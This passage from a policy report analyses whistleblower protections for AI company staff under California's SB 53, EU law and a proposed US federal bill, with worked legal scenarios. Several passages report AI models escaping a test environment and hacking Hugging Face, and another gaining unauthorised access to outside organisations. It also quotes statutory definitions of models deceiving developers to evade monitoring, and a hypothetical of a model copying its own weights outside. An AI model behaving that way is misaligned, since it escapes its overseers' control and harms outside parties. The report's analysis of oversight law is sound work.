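Meta can argue that it is only holding Wynn-Williams to a contract she signed, and that selling a memoir is different from reporting a danger to a regulator. It could investigate internal reports fairly and still enforce its contracts with former staff. But an employee deciding whether to trust Meta's promises will probably give more weight to what happened to her than to a policy document. The US labour board had also found that earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement terms at Meta were unlawfully broad.

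The institute described Meta's policy scores as "reasonable but undermined" by the company's enforcement of the agreement and other suppression of dissent. The scoring method gives such agreements little weight. Meta scored 0 on the item about exempting safety reports from confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, but full marks there would have raised its overall score by only 0.3. Meta gained 1.5 from the AI safety items, largely for a policy that outsiders cannot read. The institute's expert panel considers a company's conduct separately when it grades governance as a whole, and gave Meta a D+.

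### Whether staff know and trust their channels

There is little evidence of what AI workers think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies and found that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's system. It does not report how many people it interviewed or how large that share was, so the finding does not show how common the problem is.

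AIWI also quotes two responses to an anonymous survey, again without giving a sample size. One employee knew little about the company's procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, employees at that company risked drawing attention to themselves just by taking training on how to report a concern.

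The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies survey their staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It gave all nine companies it assessed a score of 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether employees have concerns they could raise, what stops them, and which channels they know about. The organisers plan a report but do not appear to have published any results.

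The survey will have limits, since people with a grievance may be more likely to take part and respondents can decline to name their employer. To keep out impostors, the organisers include questions that only someone inside the companies should be able to answer. AIWI has said it will not compare or rank the companies, so the report is unlikely to show whether Anthropic's staff trust their hotline more than OpenAI's staff trust the Integrity Line.

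## California's frontier AI law and its whistleblower rules

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and barred them from punishing certain employees who warn of a catastrophe. Without such a statute, a company can usually ignore its own reporting policy without breaking the law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a safety promise can now violate state law.

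### Which companies and employees it covers

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with the act, and the revenue of xAI's parent company, SpaceX, counts towards the $500 million threshold for large developers.

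The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter defines four such incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
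- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The law's whistleblower rules clearly cover a researcher who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. They might also cover an engineer who guards the company's servers, because stolen model weights could cause a loss of property. LawAI expects the definition of a covered employee to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The company must notify covered employees of their rights, and if it has notified someone, it will probably struggle to argue later that the person was never covered.

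The chapter does not protect contractors, board members or outside evaluators, although a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee. It also does not protect employees' relatives. LawAI points out that both partners in Bay Area couples often work in AI, so an employee may fear for her husband's job as well as her own.

### What they may report, and to whom

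A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may also report that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules, for example by publishing a misleading statement about its safety framework. In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

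A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The act does not protect a report to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the act does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, since the act puts that office in charge of enforcement.

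The Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers. LawAI criticises the lack of any confidentiality requirement for reports to the state, but an older law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The caller may have less protection after that.

The act also covers contracts, which the older section 1102.5 does not clearly do. A developer may not make or enforce any contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. Under this rule, OpenAI's old exit agreement would have been unlawful if it had kept a safety researcher from contacting the Attorney General, but the company could still have asked her not to criticise it in the press.

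### The threshold for catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
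- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes cyberattacks that criminals direct with a model's help, however much harm they cause. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information from a model that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

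The casualty threshold is the most awkward part for an employee deciding whether to report. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that an employee who foresees 49 deaths would not meet it. Because AI risks are new and uncertain, an employee may have good evidence of danger but no reliable way to estimate how many people would be harmed. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal test of a "substantial and specific danger", which has no casualty threshold.

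### What developers must provide

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace and give equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it.

A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. AIWI noted in January that OpenAI's written policy did not explicitly commit to the quarterly reports or the notices.

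If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, so an accused chief executive does not automatically receive it in the quarterly report. But the act does not name anyone to investigate in the chief executive's place, and it does not stop another director from passing on the complaint.

The word "reasonable" leaves companies a lot of freedom. For example, they could have their own lawyers run the channel, despite the conflict of interest. LawAI also notes that the act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. A company that lets only covered employees use the channel will have fewer possible reporters to consider.

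SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the reporting channel than for winning a retaliation claim. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but to win a retaliation claim she needs reasonable cause for that belief. Employees may miss the difference because company policies often use "good faith" to mean a reasonable belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion has used the channel properly, yet the act may not protect her if the company works out who she is and fires her.

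### If the company retaliates

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test from Wallen Lawson's case. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to the developer's action against her, the developer has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. The order stays in effect during an appeal. This could be the most valuable remedy for someone with a work visa or unvested equity, because a court might order the company to keep employing her before she loses either. The company could still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

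If a whistleblower wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, reinstatement or damages, and that it lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI thinks a successful whistleblower could recover damages anyway, since SB 53 adds to the remedies in other California laws.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower laws, and it can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a required document. A large developer could therefore face a state penalty 100 times larger for withholding a safety report than for firing an employee who pointed this out.

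### Three reports

Suppose a researcher at a large developer tests models for biological risks. Her results suggest that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and she doubts the safeguards will prevent this. The company has followed its framework and published an accurate summary of its tests, and it plans to release the model anyway. As far as she can tell, it has broken no law, but she writes to the Attorney General.

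SB 53 protects an employee who assesses catastrophic risks and reports, before a model's release, that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The act lists this kind of help among the risks it covers, and an outbreak could easily injure more than 50 people, which is the act's threshold. The company might reply that the same instructions are already on the internet. She could answer that objection well if she had compared people using the model with people using only a search engine. But the Attorney General may not be able to do much with her report. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when nobody has broken the law, so the act could save her job without delaying the release.

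Suppose an engineer who builds the company's billing software reads her results on an internal forum and sends the same warning. He has no responsibility for safety incidents, so he isn't a covered employee. Section 1102.5 protects every employee, but only for reports of a broken law, and no law was broken here. If the company fires him, he may have to rely on the courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this rule gives AI workers in California significant rights.

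His position would be much better if the company's framework required an outside review before release and the company had skipped it. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so skipping the review would violate SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect him if he told his manager, the Attorney General or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees not covered by its own whistleblower rules. Section 1102.5 would likewise protect the San Francisco engineer who found no record of a biological-weapons test, if her employer is a large developer that promised the test in its framework. Both engineers would do well to report the breach of the framework along with the danger.

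In the third case, a covered safety researcher finds that an assistant her company sells to clinics sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. She expects this to kill about 20 patients over the next year. The chapter would not protect her report of the danger. Twenty deaths are too few for SB 53, bad medical advice is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct, and deaths in different clinics on different days are not a single incident. The last two reasons would still apply if she expected 200 deaths.

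Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking another law. For example, the company might have told clinics that it had checked the doses when it had not, which could be false advertising. If the company was honest about its testing and the product was merely dangerous, she might have no statutory protection in California.

### How the protection narrowed

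SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of risks even when no law has been broken. Until a few weeks before it passed, Wiener's SB 53 would have protected such reports by every employee.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the draft as it stood in July. The table compares that draft with the law Newsom signed.

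| | July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may warn of a danger | Any employee of a large developer | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside firms that work on safety | The developer could not stop them from reporting | No protection |
| What they may report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
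| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Where the harm comes from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty figure broadened the law, but every other change in the table narrowed it. Most came in amendments between 2 and 5 September. According to a second analysis, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The committee also wrote that "red-teamers", who attack models to find their weaknesses, and auditors lost their protection when legislators removed contractors from the bill.

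Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still objected to the whistleblower section after these changes. They argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for one industry, and that researchers working on new technology may reasonably disagree about what counts as a danger. They wanted a clear standard, which a test of illegality would provide. Their argument is serious, but in support of it they mistakenly wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health; it covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. Anthropic backed the amended bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its merits.

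It is not known who asked for the narrower definition of a whistleblower. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the amendments in December 2025, asked Wiener soon after the bill passed, and he said he could not recall the details. His spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. The legislature released letters from companies and campaign groups but no communications with Wiener's office.

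### Whether the protection is an illusion

Several groups that had supported the early drafts were disappointed by the final law. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower coverage "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Luskin concluded that the law's vague definitions made it "all but unusable for whistleblowers". Critics told San Francisco Public Press that the law appears to protect whistleblowers but actually shields companies from most of them.

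Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets, and that protecting more people could lead to more unfair use of the law. The sponsors were trying to balance those worries against public safety. Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. The newspaper pointed out that federal laws for aviation, railways and carmakers already do this and also protect contractors.

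Gandhi's argument only partly explains the narrowing. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to the press. A billing engineer who wrote to the Attorney General would not be publishing a trade secret. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report to another agency.

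But some of the criticism goes too far. The law lets covered employees report a danger before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press misread it, reporting that employees are protected only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe, and listing reports made before any harm as unprotected in its comparison table. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected warnings before the harm occurred, he answered "before or after", and the text supports him. Rosenberg's crystal ball comparison is also an exaggeration, because an employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof that the disaster would happen.

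The critics also give too little weight to section 1102.5, which now protects any employee of a large developer who reports that it has failed to follow its framework, misled the public about its compliance or missed a deadline for reporting an incident. Employees are therefore fairly well protected when they report that a company has broken its commitments, but poorly protected when the company is following inadequate rules. A developer can also narrow what its employees may report by promising less in its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

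### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June had its own protection for employees and contractors. According to San Francisco Public Press, the state will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

AI workers in New York are probably better off because Section 740 has no casualty threshold and is not limited to safety staff. LawAI reads it as covering serious harm to even one person. The researcher who feared 20 deaths from wrong doses would have a strong claim in New York.

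### Use so far

No retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public. The closest case is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he repeatedly warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In his complaint, he argues that his warnings were proved right when Grok compared itself to Hitler.

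These are Kim's allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. SB 53 is unlikely to help him in any case, because it took effect in January 2026, after he had left xAI. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, dates his departure to September 2025.

The main public accusation of an SB 53 breach has come from the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group that had supported the bill. In September 2026 it said OpenAI may have violated the law with its latest model releases. The group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe the same thing could report it to the Attorney General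 under section 1102.5, whatever their job.

A larger gap became clear that July, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. If the company had kept quiet, it would not have violated SB 53's reporting rules, so an employee outside safety work who told the state would have needed to find some other law that the company had broken. A covered employee could have argued that the escape revealed a catastrophic risk, but she would have had to connect it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

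The July 2025 draft might have covered the break-in, since it counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Wiener now says it was a mistake to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or testing. The company wants developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If California also made developers report such incidents, any employee could safely tell the state about one her company had hidden.

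The number of people who have used the law is not yet known. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and combine all companies' figures, and it does not have to include reports from employees outside safety work.

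## European Union whistleblower law applied to AI

SB 53 protects a small group of employees who warn of a catastrophe, while European Union law protects almost anyone who reports a problem they learned of through work. The report must concern a breach of EU law, which since 2 August 2026 has explicitly included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

Whistleblower protection in the European Union comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). It sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, so an employee who sues her company relies on the national law, such as Ireland's, France's or Germany's.

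### Whom the directive protects

The directive covers employees, the self-employed, contractors' and suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees and volunteers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues who help with a report and relatives who could suffer for it at work have the same protection. SB 53 leaves out most of these people.

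The report must concern an area of law that the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health, personal data or network security. The reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true and falls within the directive's scope. She can also report a breach that is very likely but has not happened yet, an attempt to conceal a breach, or a practice that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

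### Channels and deadlines

Every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have someone impartial follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It may not reveal the reporter's identity beyond the staff who handle the report unless the reporter agrees or the law requires it. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

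The directive defines feedback as telling the person who made the report what the company has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI promises only to say when it has finished reviewing a safety concern. That would not meet the directive's feedback requirement if an EU employee's concern is also a possible breach of EU law.

The reporter can skip the internal channel and go straight to a national authority, though member states must encourage internal reporting first if the company can deal with the problem and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report, then three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

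### Proving retaliation

An employee who goes to court has to show that she made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the employee than either of the main American tests, because she does not have to link her report to the dismissal. Trevor Murray lost his verdict against UBS over that link. The presumption would not have guaranteed a win for Wallen Lawson, because PPG could still have tried to justify his dismissal by pointing to his missed sales targets.

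Retaliation under the directive includes bad performance reviews, ostracism, industry blacklists and psychiatric referrals. Workers cannot sign away their rights under the directive, even by agreeing to arbitration. A confidentiality agreement or trade-secret claim fails if the whistleblower reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

A whistleblower protected by the directive is not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This could help someone who copies company files, as Margaret Mitchell did at Google, but only if the files are evidence of a breach that the directive covers. Member states must penalise companies that retaliate or obstruct reports, and people who knowingly make false reports.

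### When a reporter may go public

Unlike most American statutes, the directive protects public disclosure, as long as one of these conditions is met:

- The person reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline for feedback.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
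- She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

To meet the first condition, an employee whose company ignores her internal report for three months must still report to an authority. OpenAI's EU appendix wrongly suggests that an internal report may be enough, by describing the condition as having reported internally "and/or to a competent authority". Koivula and Koch also write "internally or externally" in their guide to the directive for AI workers. An employee who followed either text could lose her protection unless her country's law is more generous.

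Unlike the "Right to Warn" letter, the directive gives authorities a deadline, but a court might still have to decide whether the action taken was appropriate.

### How the AI Act joined the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

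Less than a month earlier, the EU had amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amendments did not change this date. They mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the general start date stayed the same.

However, the postponement reduces what staff can report for now. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products not until 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, a company that ignores them is not in breach, so an employee who wants to report it needs to find another law it has broken.

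Before August 2026, a reporter had to fit her concern into an area that the directive already covered. A chatbot that exposed users' records, for example, could be a breach of data protection law. AIWI argued that the directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took the more cautious position that protection would not apply automatically to AI Act breaches until August (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI's argument was reasonable, but a court could have rejected it and left an employee who relied on it without protection from dismissal.

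### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people professionally connected to a company that provides either such models or AI systems that the Office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it covers breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Anyone else can use a separate complaints tool, but must give their name.

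A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. She gets a secure inbox, where she can answer the Office's questions and track her report. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI called the channel's launch "excellent news", but it had advised the AI Office on the channel's policies.

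The main criticism was that the tool opened eight months before legal protection began. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that this exposed early users to retaliation. The Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's strong encryption, which doesn't help much if the company can guess who made the report.

The Office also invites reports about any other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Some of these activities may be legal, and the directive may not protect an employee who reports them.

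It is also unclear how much the Office can do with the reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office does not appear to have published any figures on use of the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether a whistleblower prompted those requests.

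### An engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer in the Dublin office of a US developer finds that several hundred accounts can copy the weights of the company's most capable model. The company has told the AI Office that only a dozen can. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity for such a model as an example of a reportable breach under Article 55 of the AI Act.

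The Irish company that employs her has more than 50 workers, so it must have an internal reporting channel. If she reports the problem on 1 September and the company acknowledges her report on 8 September, the company should tell her by 8 December what it has done about the accounts and why. She could also report to the AI Office on 1 September, without waiting for the company's response.

The directive gives people who report to the relevant EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before Article 87 took effect, still expected national reporting to give the strongest protection. Ireland then had no designated authority for AI reports, though its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could receive them. It has since created an AI office under an Act that came into operation on 31 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.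 RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* explains that the bill required Irish regulators to accept complaints about AI Act breaches, with whistleblowers protected under the directive.

An Irish authority would probably pass a report about a general-purpose model to the AI Office in Brussels, so reporting there directly should be faster. She could also report to the Commissioner in case anyone later disputes whether she chose the right recipient.

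Going to a journalist is riskier. She could argue that the danger is imminent and irreversible, because nobody can recall stolen weights. But the directive protects her only for information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. She could probably publish the number of accounts but not instructions for using them.

Her colleague in San Francisco sees the same access logs. He works for the American parent company and has no contract in the EU.

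| | Dublin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Can report through the AI Office's tool | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from retaliation for doing so | Ireland's version of the directive | None under EU law |
| Confidentiality agreement | No bar to a report needed to reveal the breach | The company could try to enforce it |
| If the company later dismisses the engineer | The company must justify the dismissal | He needs a claim under American law |
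| Disclosure to a journalist | Protected under certain conditions | No protection under EU law |

AIWI thinks Californian employees might still use the tool because it offers confidentiality, expert staff and a regulator that can act. These employees might also qualify for SEC protection if their company misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure and, ideally, a lawyer. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports, so employees should consider telling California's Attorney General as well.

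Koivula and Koch explain that protection does not depend on citizenship, and that someone with an Irish employment contract would be protected even while working in San Francisco. They also think someone based in the EU on an American contract is covered when reporting a breach of EU law.

### Where the protection stops

The directive does not protect people who warn about a danger that breaks no covered law. For example, a company might follow its own safety framework and still plan to release a model that could help someone make a virus. To be protected in the EU, a researcher who reported this would have to argue that the release breaches a rule. She could reasonably argue that the safeguards are too weak to meet the AI Act's requirement that companies assess and mitigate systemic risks from their most capable models. But if the company has met that requirement, the directive does not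 protect her.

She might still be protected in Dublin, because member states may go further than the directive and Ireland has done so. OpenAI's supplement for Ireland lists "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment" among the wrongdoings that workers can report under Irish law.

Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to cover a wider range of breaches or strengthen their protection against retaliation. Countries also differ on when workers may go public, and some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. The guide also warned that national laws might be slow to reflect Article 87.

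The directive also leaves rules on classified information and lawyer–client confidentiality in place, which could matter to staff who work on military contracts.

The hardest cases involve models that a company has not released. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether a report about risks from purely internal use would qualify for protection.

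This question became urgent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and a separate one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

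An employee in Dublin who had reported either incident before it became public would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the directive covered her report. The disagreement among experts would have helped her show that she had such grounds.

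## Proposed federal protection in the United States

California law and the EU directive both leave gaps in protection for employees who warn that a lawful AI product is dangerous. S. 1792, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect these employees nationwide. Two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced it with him, and BillTrack50 lists a fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, among the later sponsors. According to LawAI, people used to see whistleblower laws as a Democratic, pro-labour cause, but distrust of big technology companies and the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements have led Republicans to take an interest too.

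### Whom the bill covers and what they may report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays them for work. It sets no minimum size for the company or its models and applies to workers in any job, so the billing engineer whom SB 53 leaves out would qualify.

A worker may report three kinds of problem:

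- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system

In each case, a reasonable belief is enough. The clause on security lapses fits the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board, warning that spies could steal the company's models. He would not have had to show that OpenAI had broken a law or endangered the public. But the bill would not have protected him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, which he says was OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him.

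The bill would protect workers who report to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. It would also protect those who go straight to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Someone who told only a manager would have the same protection as someone who wrote to a senator, unlike Paul Somers, whom Dodd-Frank did not protect because he had reported only within his company. The bill would also cover people who testify or help in an official investigation, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

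Employees could find it hard to choose an agency, because the United States has no general AI regulator. An office that reviews only the models that companies submit voluntarily may not count as a "regulatory" agency. An employee would be safer writing to the Attorney General or a member of Congress.

### Complaints, remedies and contracts

A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The complaint would follow the procedure Congress created for airline workers, which uses the contributing-factor test. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

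The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, up to ten in some cases, but a worker must first complain to the department. The airline law sets a 90-day deadline for that complaint, and the bill does not extend it. An employee who relied on the longer limits could miss this deadline and lose her claim.

A worker who wins her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill offers no reward for the information, as the National Whistleblower Center points out in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

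No contract could waive these rights or make the worker go through private arbitration before seeking relief. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, warns in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that companies might have to revise their confidentiality agreements, reporting channels and training. It adds that a thorough human resources process is one of the best defences, because it can show that a disciplinary decision was fair and consistent.

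### The "substantial and specific danger" test

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, now known as the Whistleblower Protection Act. Congress has used it for decades, so lawyers can use earlier cases to predict how a court would apply it to AI.

One of the most useful cases is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that staff shortages were reducing patrols and that accidents on a parkway had increased. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It said that a danger is not specific if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions, and it found that Chambers's warning qualified for protection.

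The case supports the argument by Sayidali and colleagues that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, since an increase in traffic accidents was enough. But Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened, while an AI researcher may be warning about something that no model has yet done. Chambers had also gone to a newspaper, a disclosure that the law for federal employees can protect but Grassley's bill would not.

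### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

Suppose S. 1792 had already been law when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose also that an OpenAI engineer had doubted, a week earlier, that the environment would contain the model.

Her protection would depend on what she knew. If she thought only that capable models tend to escape their test environments, a court would probably call the danger speculative. Her case would be much stronger if she had found that the test machines could reach the internet through a server nobody had checked, and that the company was about to test a model's ability to find security flaws on those machines. The harm would then be likely and near. She could not have named the previously unknown flaw that the model eventually used, but she would need only a reasonable belief in the danger.

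She would also have to explain why an escape threatened public safety or national security, not just another company's data. She could argue that a model able to break into a software platform might also break into a hospital or an electricity company. She would not have to predict more than 50 casualties, which SB 53 might require.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" also make her protection uncertain. Suppose she tells her manager, who has not heard of the danger before. OpenAI has not yet had a chance to respond, so it could argue that there is no failure for her to report. If the manager adds an alarm to the server and she then writes to a senator because she thinks this is too weak, the company could argue that it responded appropriately. An engineer deciding whether to speak could not be sure which argument a court would accept.

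The clause on security lapses might help her instead, but only if the gap could let someone acquire the model. A gap that let the model copy its own weights to an outside server would probably qualify, but one that only let it send commands to other people's computers probably would not.

### The amendment to the defence bill

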